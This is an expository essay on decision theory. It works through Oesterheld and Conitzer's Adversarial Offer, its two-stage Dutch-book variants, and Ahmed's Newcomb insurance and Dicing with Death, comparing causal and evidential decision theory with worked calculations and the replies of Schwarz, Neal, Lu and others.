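A seller who is right 55% of the time and offers $2.10 can expect to take in $1,000 over 1,000 sales and pay out $945 on 450 boxes, for a profit of $55. Each buyer calculated an expected gain of at least five cents. With so small an advantage, she needs many customers to be confident of a profit. If the sales are independent, she has about a 5% chance of having lost money after 1,000 of them, and practically none after 10,000.

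The seller can also sell a box when the prize is less than twice the price, but only to a buyer who thinks one box is more likely than the other to hold money. If the prize is $1.80, he buys if he thinks one of the boxes has a probability above 5/9 of holding money. The seller would then profit even by guessing, but she couldn't be sure that he would buy.

### More boxes, paid predictions and cautious buyers

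Oesterheld and Conitzer assume two boxes, free predictions and a buyer who will buy for any positive expected gain. The calculations below extend their two conditions to other cases.

Suppose there are n boxes, the buyer may buy at most one, and the seller again puts the prize in every box she predicts he will not buy. His probabilities that she predicted each particular box add up to at most 1, so there is at least one box to which he gives a probability of 1/n or less of being the one she predicted. He therefore thinks this box holds money with probability 1 − 1/n or more, and he is certain to buy something if v exceeds cn/(n − 1). With the prize just above that figure, the seller's profit per dollar of the price approaches

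(na − 1)/(n − 1)

This is positive whenever a exceeds 1/n, the accuracy of a random guess among n boxes. The last column shows the accuracy she needs for this limit to reach ten cents per dollar.

| Boxes | Accuracy of a random guess | Prize that guarantees a sale, at a price of $1 | Accuracy for a limit of $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | over $2.00 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.333 | over $1.50 | 0.4 |
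| 5 | 0.2 | over $1.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | over $1.11 | 0.19 |

With ten boxes and a prize of $1.15, a seller who is wrong about four buyers out of five makes an average of eight cents a sale. She loses only 15 cents when she is wrong, because the prize is only slightly larger than the one-dollar price. She has to put a total of $10.35 in nine of the boxes to sell one box for a dollar, but she gets back whatever the buyer doesn't buy.

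Predictions may also cost money. If each costs K and everyone she studies buys, her profit with two boxes is c − (1 − a)v − K. With the prize just above 2c, she breaks even at an accuracy of

1/2 + K/(2c)

This has the same form as the threshold for one-boxing, 1/2 + S/(2L), with the cost of a prediction in place of the small sum and the price of a box in place of the large one. If a prediction costs ten cents, she must be right 55% of the time when she sells boxes at $1, but only 50.05% of the time at $100. She can make up for weak predictions by raising the price, as long as her customers can afford it and still value money in proportion to its amount. People who decline to buy are a bigger problem, because their predictions cost her money too. If only one in ten of those she studies buys, each sale has to cover ten predictions, and at a price of $1 she would make no profit even with perfect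 accuracy.

A buyer could also refuse to trade unless he expected to gain at least some margin m. The seller then has to offer 2(c + m) to be sure of the sale, and her break-even accuracy becomes

1/2 + m/(2(c + m))

If a buyer insists on an expected gain of $0.50 on a $1 box, the seller must raise the prize to $3, and the accuracy she needs rises to 2/3, as in the original offer. If he insists on a gain of $1, she needs an accuracy of 0.75. The required accuracy approaches 1 as the gain he insists on grows, but never reaches it, so a good enough predictor can profit from him whatever fixed gain he chooses.

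Risk aversion works similarly. Solomon uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which a person starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. He uses r(p) = p² as an example, which gives a 50% chance a weight of only 25%. A chooser in the Frustrater's game might think there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance that he predicted each box. She then values either box at $31.25 and takes the $40 in the envelope. Solomon concludes that a causal decision theorist can explain the envelope's appeal as ordinary risk aversion. She can then judge that risk aversion rational or irrational, as she would in other cases.

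In the Adversarial Offer, such a buyer values an even chance of $3 at 75 cents, so he declines if he gives both boxes those odds. The seller can guarantee a sale again by raising the prize above c/r(1/2), which here is $4, but she then needs an accuracy above 1 − r(1/2), or 0.75, to profit. Even at $3, he may still buy. Suppose he expects to decline, and thinks there is an 80% chance that she predicted this and a 10% chance that she predicted each of the boxes. Each box then has a 90% chance of holding money, which he values at $2.43, so he buys. Solomon grants the corresponding point about the Frustrater case: someone who is sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will always prefer a box.

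### Rock-paper-scissors and a game that repeats

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that rock-paper-scissors has much the same structure as their offer, and a bet on it needs no sealed boxes. Suppose a man's regular opponent offers him one round for money, which he is free to refuse. She pays him $6 if he wins, he pays her $5 if he loses, and neither pays if they tie. He knows from experience that he wins 30% of their rounds and loses 40%. At those rates, he would lose an average of 20 cents a round (0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20).

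CDT tells him to play. Let x, y and z be his probabilities that she will throw rock, paper and scissors. His three throws are then worth

rock: 6z − 5y

paper: 6x − 5z

scissors: 6y − 5x

The three values add up to x + y + z, which is 1, so at least one throw is worth 33 cents or more to him, whatever he expects from her. Refusing is worth nothing. She profits if she wins more than six in eleven (about 54.5%) of the rounds that aren't ties, and at present she wins four in seven (about 57.1%). The box formula gives the same threshold if we treat his $5 stake as the price and the $11 he gets back when he wins as the prize. If she paid $5.01 for his wins, he would still have to play, and she would need to win barely more than half of the rounds that aren't ties.

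Losses can accumulate in a repeated game. In each round, the player writes down zero or one, or leaves. If a predictor correctly predicted the digit, the player loses $1 and faces the same choice again. If the predictor was wrong, he gains $3 and the game ends. A causal decision theorist always believes that one of the digits has at least a 50% chance of differing from the prediction, so he values another round at $1 or more and stays. Each round amounts to paying $1 for a box that contains $4 if the predictor was wrong, so he loses on average if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.75. Against a 90% accurate predictor, he loses $1 nine times on average before he gains $3, which leaves him $6 poorer. Against a perfect predictor, he loses $1 every round and the game never ends. Keeping a record of his losses wouldn't help him, because he would only learn how accurate the predictor is, which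 he doesn't use in his calculation.

### Whether the loss depends on evidential reasoning

A causal decision theorist can object that "expected loss" already assumes the rival theory. The 25-cent figure uses EDT's conditional probability, but by his own calculation he expects to gain at least fifty cents. Solomon makes this reply about the Frustrater. To defend taking the envelope regardless of one's attitude to risk, Solomon argues, one could only point to the low average payoff of those who take a box, and causal decision theorists have already rejected that kind of reasoning.

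However, the seller's profit doesn't depend on how anyone defines an expectation. After 1,000 sales at an accuracy of 0.75, she will have taken in $1,000 and paid out about $750. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it doesn't matter which of the two theories she follows. Both theories imply that she gets richer at the buyers' expense, but they differ on whether this gives an individual buyer a reason to decline.

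Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller about what the box is worth. CDT lets him treat his past choice as evidence about what she predicted, so he concludes that the box is empty with probability 0.75 and is worth 75 cents. If a passer-by offered him 80 cents for it unopened, he would accept and lose 20 cents for certain, even though he had valued the box at $1.50 or more a moment earlier and has since learned only what he decided to do. He could also foresee this change of mind before he paid, and the seller can charge him a fee for avoiding the offer altogether.

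In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist's best reply was that a friend who could see into the opaque box would want her to take both. This argument gives less support to buying a box here. At least one box always holds $3, so the friend would never want the buyer to decline, but she would want him to buy a full box, and three buyers in four choose an empty one. Declining can still be right even though some other option is always better. Spencer and Wells describe a choice among three boxes in which the middle one holds $9, and one of the outer two holds $10 while the other is empty. The middle box is certain not to be the best, yet someone who can't tell the outer boxes apart should obviously take it. CDT also recommends the middle box, because by its own probabilities an outer box is worth only $5.

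CDT values one of the seller's boxes above its price, so this example can't settle the matter by itself. But it does remove one argument for buying, and the remaining case rests on the probabilities the buyer held before he counted his own decision as evidence. Spencer and Wells think those probabilities are a poor guide in games of this kind. If the chooser in the Frustrater's game becomes confident that she will take box A, she also becomes confident that B is the better choice, so she can't know both what she will choose and that it is best by CDT. In Newcomb's problem she can know both, so Spencer and Wells still recommend taking two boxes there. Borchert and Spencer show how hard it is to build a general theory that recommends both the envelope in the Frustrater's game and two boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT gives only the first verdict and CDT only the second, while two newer theories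 that give both face difficulties when the two problems are combined.

### A buyer with more than one set of probabilities

The proof that CDT must buy assumes that the buyer has a single set of probabilities for the three predictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal decision theorist who instead keeps several sets in mind, perhaps because he sees no good basis for settling on one. These include a set on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is. He judges each option by the set that is worst for it, a rule known as maxmin.

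Suppose his sets of probabilities give B1 anything from a 25% to a 75% chance of holding money, and B2 the remaining chance. The worst case for each box is a 25% chance, which makes buying it worth 0.25 × $3 − $1, an expected loss of 25 cents. Declining is worth $0 on every set, so he declines. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the dominance argument holds on every set. He therefore avoids losing money to the seller while keeping the principle that makes CDT attractive.

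How well this protects him depends on the width of his range, because he declines only if the lowest probability he considers for each box is below the payoff ratio c/v. If his range runs only from 45% to 55%, he values each box at $1.35 or more and buys, and a seller with an accuracy of 0.75 makes her usual 25 cents. If it runs from 1 − a to a, where a is the seller's true accuracy, his worst case for a box is (1 − a)v − c, which is what buyers gain or lose on average. He then buys only when the seller would lose money on the sale, as an evidential decision theorist would. But he has to base the range on the seller's accuracy, which is irrelevant to his choice under ordinary CDT.

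Keeping the range from 25% to 75% would also make the buyer turn down boxes from a seller who was merely guessing, even though buyers gain fifty cents on average on those boxes. This caution conflicts with a principle that some philosophers hold as well. In the simplest case, where exactly one box is full, bets on B1 and B2 are complementary, meaning that one wins whenever the other loses. The principle is that a rational person offered two such bets on good enough terms should always accept one of them, and anyone with a single set of probabilities does. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that following it costs the buyer money in their offer. They cite the philosopher Seamus Bradley, who argues that someone with imprecise probabilities should not follow it.

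## Offers in two stages that turn an average loss into a certain one

A *Dutch book* is a set of deals that a person accepts by her own standards and that together lose her money whatever happens. Selling a single box in the Adversarial Offer is a Dutch book only if the seller never makes a mistake, because then every purchased box is empty. At an accuracy of 0.75, one buyer in four gains $2, so a causal decision theorist can still dispute which average matters, which he couldn't do if the loss were the same in every case.

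Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding a choice before the sale. They point out that a buyback offer after the sale might not work, even though the buyer would accept 90 cents for the box once he owned it. He knows the rules in advance, and may not buy the box if he expects to sell it back.

### Sunday, Monday and Tuesday

In the *Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out*, the seller predicts on Sunday what the buyer will do on Tuesday and fills the boxes accordingly. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. If he refuses, he faces the usual offer on Tuesday, with boxes at $1 each, a prize of $3 and a seller who is right 75% of the time. He knows all this on Monday but can't yet commit to a choice for Tuesday.

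| On Monday | On Tuesday | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| He pays | No sale | −$0.20 for certain |
| He refuses | He buys a box | −$1 or +$2, average −$0.25 |
| He refuses | He declines | $0 for certain |

CDT recommends paying, even though he could refuse both offers and keep all his money. On Monday, he can predict but not control what he will choose on Tuesday. He foresees that he will follow CDT and buy a box, which has only a one in four chance of holding money. Refusing to pay therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, which is worse than losing 20 cents.

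The seller need not predict whether the buyer will pay on Monday, because the fee is the same whatever the boxes contain. She also doesn't need to know more than he does. Some would say that a bookmaker with inside information isn't running a genuine Dutch book, so Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed.

The problem is the buyer's choice on Tuesday. Someone who is going to buy a box should be willing to pay 20 cents to be stopped. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a person who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

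### The largest fee he will pay

With a price c, a prize v and an accuracy a, going ahead with the sale is worth (1 − a)v − c to the buyer on Monday. He will therefore pay any fee below

c − (1 − a)v

This equals the seller's average profit on a single sale, which is $0.25 with the original sums and $0.475 if the prize is $2.10 and the accuracy is still 0.75. The fee can be positive whenever the accuracy exceeds the seller's break-even point, 1 − c/v, so anyone who predicts well enough to profit from selling boxes can collect a guaranteed sum instead. A seller who is right only 51% of the time could charge a penny if she offered a prize of $2.01, since the buyer would pay up to 1.5 cents.

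A seller who cares only about her average profit would rather he refused to pay the $0.20, because a sale earns her five cents more on average. Charging 1,000 customers $0.20 each brings her exactly $200, whereas 1,000 sales would bring her $250 on average, give or take about $41. Certainty matters more to a weaker predictor. The seller with an accuracy of 0.55 and a $2.10 prize made an average profit of $55 over 1,000 sales, but risked losing money. She could be sure of $50 by charging each customer five cents instead.

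Risk aversion can protect a buyer from the single sale, but it makes him willing to pay more to avoid it. Take the buyer from Solomon's example, who gives a probability p the weight p². He is certain to buy if the prize is above $4. At an accuracy of 0.6 and a prize of $4.10, the seller would lose an average of 64 cents per sale. But on Monday the buyer gives his 40% chance of winning a weight of only 16%, so he values the sale at 0.16 × $4.10 − $1, or about −$0.34. He would therefore pay up to 34 cents to avoid a sale on which the seller would lose money on average. If the prize is just high enough to guarantee a purchase, he will pay something to avoid the sale at any accuracy above one half. Solomon argues that a different two-stage case, Spencer's Two Doors, creates no extra problem for risk-averse causalists, but this calculation suggests that the box sale does.

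### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed had already used two-stage problems against CDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). His *Newcomb insurance* begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

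| Her choices | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

She has already chosen her boxes when she bets, so under CDT she can treat that choice as evidence. If his accuracy is p, betting that he was right is worth 25p − 75(1 − p) dollars, which is positive when p exceeds 0.75. Above that accuracy, she should make that bet according to both CDT and EDT. But whichever boxes she chose first, the bet leaves her with $50 less, in both columns, than making the opposite choice at both stages.

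The threshold depends on the terms of the bet. Suppose a bet that he is right wins g or loses l, and the opposite bet has the same stakes reversed. She should then back him when his accuracy p exceeds l/(g + l), and she ends up l − g short of the better plan. If g is $49 and l is $51, an accuracy above 0.51 would be enough, but the shortfall would be only $2.

This shortfall is a missed gain, and an evidential decision theorist has it too. Against an 80% predictor, she takes one box, bets that he was right, and averages $85. People who follow the plan that pays more than hers whatever he predicted average $15. Neal explains that Ahmed knew this and wanted to undermine the complaint that one-boxers could have done better whatever the predictor did. The same complaint applies to a causal decision theorist in Newcomb insurance.

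Another of Ahmed's cases, *Psycho Insurance*, produces an actual loss. Pressing a button costs the chooser $1 if the predictor foresaw that she would press it, and pays her $1 if he didn't. Afterwards she may bet that his prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The bet is again worthwhile if his accuracy is above 0.75. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 whatever he predicted. Ahmed calls this a Dutch book against CDT, but CDT recommends pressing only if she thinks he probably didn't expect her to. The person offering the button can't rely on her thinking so, whereas the box seller knows that a CDT buyer will buy.

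The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds in *A dutch book against CDT?* that her opinion about the prediction should change as she deliberates. If she becomes sure that she won't press, she will also think he foresaw this and expect to win 50 cents on the bet. Pressing may look best to someone who already expects to press, and the same may be true of not pressing. Schwarz's version of CDT picks the better of the two, so she keeps her money.

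### Whether the predictor could be accurate enough

Neal argues that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance without simulating people's thoughts, even if the required accuracy were only 0.8. He considers a causal decision theorist who chooses a plan for both stages at once. She rules out both plans that bet on the predictor being right, because each has an alternative that pays more whatever he predicted. Taking one box and betting against the predictor pays a certain $75. Taking both boxes and betting against him is worth 200q − 25 dollars, where q is her probability that he predicted one box, so it is better if q exceeds one half. But q falls as she leans towards taking both boxes, which makes taking one look better, and rises as she leans towards taking one, which makes taking both look better.

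Neal imagines that she has a button for switching her provisional choice, and a hidden clock that will make it final. She would keep pressing the button, and her final choice might depend on a passing thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair, so she would in effect be randomizing. A predictor who relied on facts such as her age and education would be right only half the time, so she would have no reason to bet on him. A detailed simulation might do better, but then she couldn't tell whether she was the simulation or the real person. Neal calculates that in that case CDT would agree with EDT that she should take one box and bet that the predictor was right, for about $125. He doubts that even a simulation could predict her choice, because the smallest inaccuracy might change the result.

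His argument works best against someone who chooses both stages together. Someone who takes them one at a time knows that she will bet on the predictor, which changes the payoffs she expects at the first stage. If she thinks she will take one box, her expected payoff is $125 for taking one and $25 for taking both. If she thinks she will take both, it is $25 for taking both and a loss of $75 for taking one. Whichever choice she expects to make looks better to her, so she has no reason to keep switching, and a predictor could learn which choice people like her usually make. Neal acknowledges this way of choosing but doubts that a reflective person would let her first impression decide.

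He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. Even in the single sale, the buyer has a reason to waver, because once he expects to buy one box, the other looks better. If his final choice were a coin toss between the boxes, the seller's accuracy would be 0.5. With a prize of $3, the buyer would then expect to gain 50 cents on Tuesday, so he would pay nothing on Monday. A buyer who takes whichever box looked better at first remains predictable, and the seller can still charge him.

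### Disputing Tuesday's purchase

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a causal decision theorist should buy a box on Tuesday. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer get that result because they use the probabilities the buyer holds before deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a choice must still have the highest expected value when the buyer makes it. No choice on Tuesday does, because if the buyer is about to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is about to decline, both boxes probably contain $3. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. As long as the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit and shouldn't pay the fee.

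If the seller *can* foresee what the buyer will end up doing, no state of mind is stable, not even indecision. Schwarz thinks declining is still intuitively better than buying, and if so, the problem disappears. He also considers the view that no option is then rationally permissible or impermissible. A buyer who expects to buy a box anyway would be right to pay on Monday, but Schwarz doesn't think the purchase that makes paying sensible would have been permissible under CDT.

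Schwarz's first answer changes the offer, because Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the seller is right 75% of the time about what the buyer finally does. His second answer keeps the stipulation but relies on an intuition that CDT's calculations don't support. On those calculations, one of the boxes looks better to the buyer than declining, whatever fixed probabilities he holds.

Gallow has a two-stage case in which Schwarz's preferred version of CDT does recommend a losing choice. The chooser takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. A predictor has already forecast which box she will end up with. He put nothing in that box, $100 in the box she could swap it for, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose she takes A. If he predicted A, B holds $100 and A is empty, and if he predicted B, B is empty and A holds the debt. B is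 worth $100 more than A in both cases, so she pays $60 to swap. Against a perfect predictor she ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while people who keep their first box break even.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. The swap harms her only if he predicted C, in which case B is worth $200 less than A. So the swap is worth $60 to her as long as she thinks the probability that he predicted C is below 2/15. If his mistakes are evenly split between the other two boxes, an accuracy above 11/15, or about 73%, is enough. People who swap then lose an average of $60.

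Schwarz admits that paying for the swap seems odd. He replies that the set-up disadvantages causal decision theorists, because the predictor tends to put the debt in the first box of someone who will swap and nothing in the first box of someone who won't.

### A change of perspective, or a policy

A causal decision theorist could also accept both payments and say that a person's perspective legitimately changes over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before the predictor's examination, but taking both boxes afterwards, when the chooser can no longer influence the prediction. Few philosophers hold this against CDT. EDT is similarly inconsistent. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay to commit to one-boxing before seeing what they contain, but would take both after looking.

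Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these examples but answer that in each one, something happens between the two decisions that removes the chooser's influence or her uncertainty. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer has learned nothing since. His opinion of the purchase changes only because it has become his current choice. They also point out that defenders of such changes of mind often argue that the changes don't lead to a Dutch book, but here they do. Oesterheld and Conitzer urge caution about judging theories by sequences of decisions, but someone who refuses to consider sequences must still deal with the single sale.

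In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a discussion of Newcomb insurance, Schwarz compares a person's future choices to someone else's. Two prisoners can both do badly even though each does as well as he can, and the buyer likewise controls only one of his two decisions at a time. The comparison explains why he pays on Monday, but it doesn't justify his purchase on Tuesday. Schwarz also points out a weakness in the comparison when discussing Gallow's case. The prisoners do badly because they want different things, while a person who cares only about her total winnings wants the same thing at both stages.

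Inconsistency over time may be too common to count against CDT in particular. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (*Theory & Decision*, 2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind these charges, any decision theory satisfying two attractive postulates faces a similar problem. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. In the opt-out case, though, an evidential decision theorist who expects to remain one refuses both offers and loses nothing.

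The buyer could avoid the fee by choosing a policy for both days and sticking to it, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer call *policy-CDT*. His four policies are to pay on Monday, or to refuse and then buy B1, B2 or nothing. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying, whatever the seller predicted, so he never pays. But her prediction is already fixed on Monday, so he still expects to profit from buying at least one of the boxes. He therefore chooses to refuse and buy a box, and loses an average of 25 cents, five cents more than the fee.

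It is also hard to say when a policy should begin. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes. Few causal decision theorists would want such an unrelated decision to change the answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account, makes Monday's decision. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep him from buying a box. It is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend to a couple.

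## How randomising and further deliberation raise the accuracy required

All the box sales so far assume that the buyer can't choose at random in a way the seller fails to predict. If he tosses a fair coin to decide between B1 and B2, she will be right about his choice half the time at best, however well she knows him. Suppose she predicted B1 and put $3 in B2. He picks B2 half the time, so on average he receives $1.50 for the $1 he paid, a gain of 50 cents. The same is true if she predicted B2. If she predicted that he would decline, both boxes contain $3 and he gains $2.

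The seller can't solve this by changing the prize, because any prize large enough to guarantee that a causal decision theorist will buy also gives a coin-tosser a profit on average. To guarantee the sale, she has to make the prize v more than twice the price c, and a coin-tosser gains at least v/2 − c on average.

The coin has to be fair, or nearly so. If it picks B1 60% of the time and she knows this, she can predict B1 every time and be right 60% of the time. On average, he still gains 20 cents if the prize is $3, but he loses 12 cents if it is $2.20.

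Most sellers would face a mixture of customers. Suppose that a share f of buyers toss fair coins and that she predicts the rest with an accuracy of 0.9. Her accuracy over all buyers is

0.5f + 0.9(1 − f) = 0.9 − 0.4f

With a $1 price and a $2.20 prize, she needs an accuracy of 1 − 1/2.2, or about 0.545. She therefore makes money until f reaches about 0.89, because up to that point the predictable buyers lose more in total than the coin-tossers win.

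| Prize | A coin-tosser's average gain | A predictable buyer's average loss | Share of coin-tossers at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.70 | 0.58 |
| $2.20 | $0.10 | $0.78 | 0.89 |
| $2.10 | $0.05 | $0.79 | 0.94 |
| $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.80 | 0.99 |

With the prize at $2.02, the seller makes about three cents a sale even if 95% of her customers toss coins. The same figures apply to a single buyer who sometimes tosses a coin and otherwise follows his habits.

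### Why CDT never strictly prefers the coin

A causal decision theorist has no particular reason to toss a coin to choose between the boxes. By his calculation, tossing is worth the average of what the two boxes are worth, which can't exceed the value of the better box. The buyer in the earlier example gives B1 a 40% chance of holding money and B2 a 70% chance. With a $3 prize, he expects to gain 20 cents from B1, $1.10 from B2 and 65 cents from tossing, so he buys B2.

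Tossing a coin to choose a box is never better than buying one outright, and it is as good only when the two boxes look equally good. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone can follow CDT perfectly and settle every tie alphabetically. They add that if B1 always contained an extra cent, a buyer who thought both boxes equally likely to hold the prize would prefer B1.

EDT, by contrast, recommends tossing the coin. Without a coin, an evidential decision theorist declines the offer. Her decision to toss is evidence only that the seller's prediction will be right half the time, so tossing is worth 50 cents to her. A causal decision theorist, who would lose money on average without the coin, sees no advantage in tossing it.

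### Dicing with Death

CDT forbids paying anything for the coin. Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses this fact to build a counterexample to CDT. It extends Death in Damascus, a 1978 case by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city in advance by predicting where the man would be, and his predictions are very good. The man survives if he is in the other city. In Ahmed's version, a merchant also offers, for a small fee, to let the man choose his city by a coin toss that even Death can't predict.

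Lu, in *On Dicing with Death* (2018), goes through Ahmed's proof. Count survival as 10 units, death as 0 and the fee as d, and let x be the man's probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. By CDT's calculation, his options are worth

going to Aleppo: 10x

staying in Damascus: 10(1 − x)

tossing the coin: 5 − d

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which is better than 5 − d. The proof resembles the one showing that the buyer buys a box.

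The accuracy at which the coin is worth its price follows from the survival rates. If Death is right with probability a about people who simply choose a city, they average 10(1 − a). People who toss average 5 − d. The coin therefore does better when

a > 1/2 + d/10

A fee of 0.1 makes the break-even accuracy 0.51, and a fee of 1 makes it 0.6. At a fee of 5, half the value of a life, the coin isn't worth buying even if Death is infallible. In general the threshold is 1/2 + d/L, where d is the fee and L is the difference in value between surviving and dying. In Newcomb's problem, the small sum S raised the threshold by only S/(2L), because greater accuracy both helped one-boxers and hurt two-boxers, whereas here it hurts people who choose a city but doesn't affect those who toss the coin.

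The same calculation applies to the box sale. Suppose a buyer can rent a fair coin for ten cents. With a $3 prize, using the coin to choose a box does better than choosing without it if the seller's accuracy exceeds 1/2 + 0.10/3, or about 0.533. Against a seller who is right 75% of the time, a buyer who rented the coin would on average gain 40 cents, while a causal decision theorist, who would not rent it, would lose 25 cents.

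### Whether the man in Damascus can be predicted

Schwarz, in a 2017 reply also called *Dicing with death*, says that Ahmed's argument ignores what happens as the man deliberates. Once he leans towards staying, he has reason to think Death is in Damascus, and Aleppo looks better. He can't settle on either city, so he ends up undecided, and something other than his reasons must break the tie. From his own point of view this is as random as a coin, and it costs nothing. Whether he should have paid the merchant depends on what Death can predict. Schwarz compares the average results:

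| What Death can predict | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT comes out ahead in two rows and behind in one, the row that matches Ahmed's story. A Death who predicts tie-breaks imperfectly falls between that row and the top one. If he predicts them with accuracy a, the undecided man averages 10(1 − a), so the coin is worth buying when a exceeds 1/2 + d/10, the same threshold as before.

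Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision when Death can foresee how the indecision will end, because an undecided man would then expect to meet Death, and any definite option would look better to him. Tossing the coin isn't stable either, because someone sure that he will toss could save the fee by riding straight to Aleppo. CDT therefore permits none of the options, which Schwarz finds a little awkward but not absurd. He tests the intuition behind Ahmed's case by raising the fee to the loss of both arms. A man confident that he will toss would then think that going straight to Aleppo gave him a fair chance of surviving with his arms intact. Schwarz also suggests that CDT might rank the unstable options by how well each turns out for someone who has settled on it. Tossing ranks best by that measure, so the added rule would give the verdict Ahmed wants.

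Lu is less willing to grant that Death could be so accurate. If Death works from statistics about the man's past, they won't cover a situation he has never been in. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation will stop at the point of indecision, because nothing in the reasoning determines what happens next. The simulation argument has a gap, because a tie-break that seems random to the man may still follow from facts about him, such as a habit of choosing whatever he thought of first, and a sufficiently detailed simulation would include that habit.

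Lu also argues that even if Death were that accurate, the man should refuse the coin, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, so the gadget deprives him of information, and CDT recommends it. In the second, he picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. The gadget can't affect his dive, and Lu thinks the kicker would get only a scar from using it. Lu suspects that people who favor Ahmed's coin are picturing the first goalkeeper. That may be true of some of them, but if the second goalkeeper keeps up his record against everyone who chooses a side deliberately, 1,000 kickers without the gadget will score about 10 goals and 1,000 with it about 500. Lu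 accepts that causal decision theorists would fare badly in such a case and blames the situation they are in.

Levinstein and Soares draw the opposite lesson in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They think Ahmed's case shows that CDT considers too narrow a range of hypotheses about what depends on the agent's choice, and they use the case to argue for functional decision theory.

### Emptying the boxes

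If customers toss coins, the seller can respond as Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, by filling the boxes as usual but removing the money if she detects that the buyer is choosing at random. She might see him take out a coin or, more futuristically, detect the brain activity of someone reciting a counting rhyme. Randomising now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so even a causal decision theorist has to take it into account. He goes back to buying a box without randomising, and the original argument applies again.

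They note that her observation needn't be perfect, and the requirement turns out to be surprisingly weak. Let s be the probability that she notices a toss, and t the probability of a false alarm, in which she empties the boxes of someone who didn't toss. By CDT's calculation, the better box is worth (1 − t)mv − c, where m is the buyer's probability that she put money in it. Tossing is worth (1 − s)kv − c, where k is the average of that probability for the two boxes. Since m is at least as large as k, he prefers to buy outright whenever s exceeds t. He is certain to buy something if (1 − t)v/2 is more than c. The seller therefore needs

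t < s and t < 1 − 2c/v

With a $3 prize, the second condition allows false alarms up to a third of the time. Suppose she notices only 20% of tosses and raises false alarms 10% of the time. A buyer who thinks the boxes equally likely to have been filled expects to gain 20 cents by tossing and 35 cents by buying outright, so he buys outright. If her predictions are right 75% of the time, and her false alarms are unrelated to her mistakes, on average he loses 32.5 cents, whereas he would have gained 20 cents by tossing.

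To profit from people who toss regardless, she has to notice more of them. They lose money on average once s exceeds 1 − 2c/v, which is one third for a $3 prize and one eleventh for a $2.20 prize.

A false-alarm rate of t reduces the average value of the prize to (1 − t)v, but she can raise v to make up for it, so false alarms don't raise the accuracy she needs in her predictions. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, she must offer a prize of more than $2.22 on a $1 box to guarantee a sale. If the prize is just above that, she still makes money as long as she is right slightly more than half the time.

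Predicting that the buyer will toss, without being able to see him do it, is a much less reliable method. Suppose she leaves both boxes empty when she expects a toss. Her decision is already made when he chooses, so tossing carries no causal penalty. And if he thinks she probably expected a toss, he will think both boxes are probably empty and keep his dollar. Let g be his probability that she expected one. His probabilities that the two boxes hold money now add up to at least 1 − g instead of 1, so he is certain to buy only if

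(1 − g)v/2 > c

With a $3 prize, the guarantee fails once g reaches one third. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the seller could offer bigger prizes to more suspicious buyers. If g is one half, the prize has to be above $4, and she profits only if more than 75% of the boxes she sells are empty. In general, that share has to exceed (1 + g)/2. She also has to know what each buyer believes, which the original offer didn't require.

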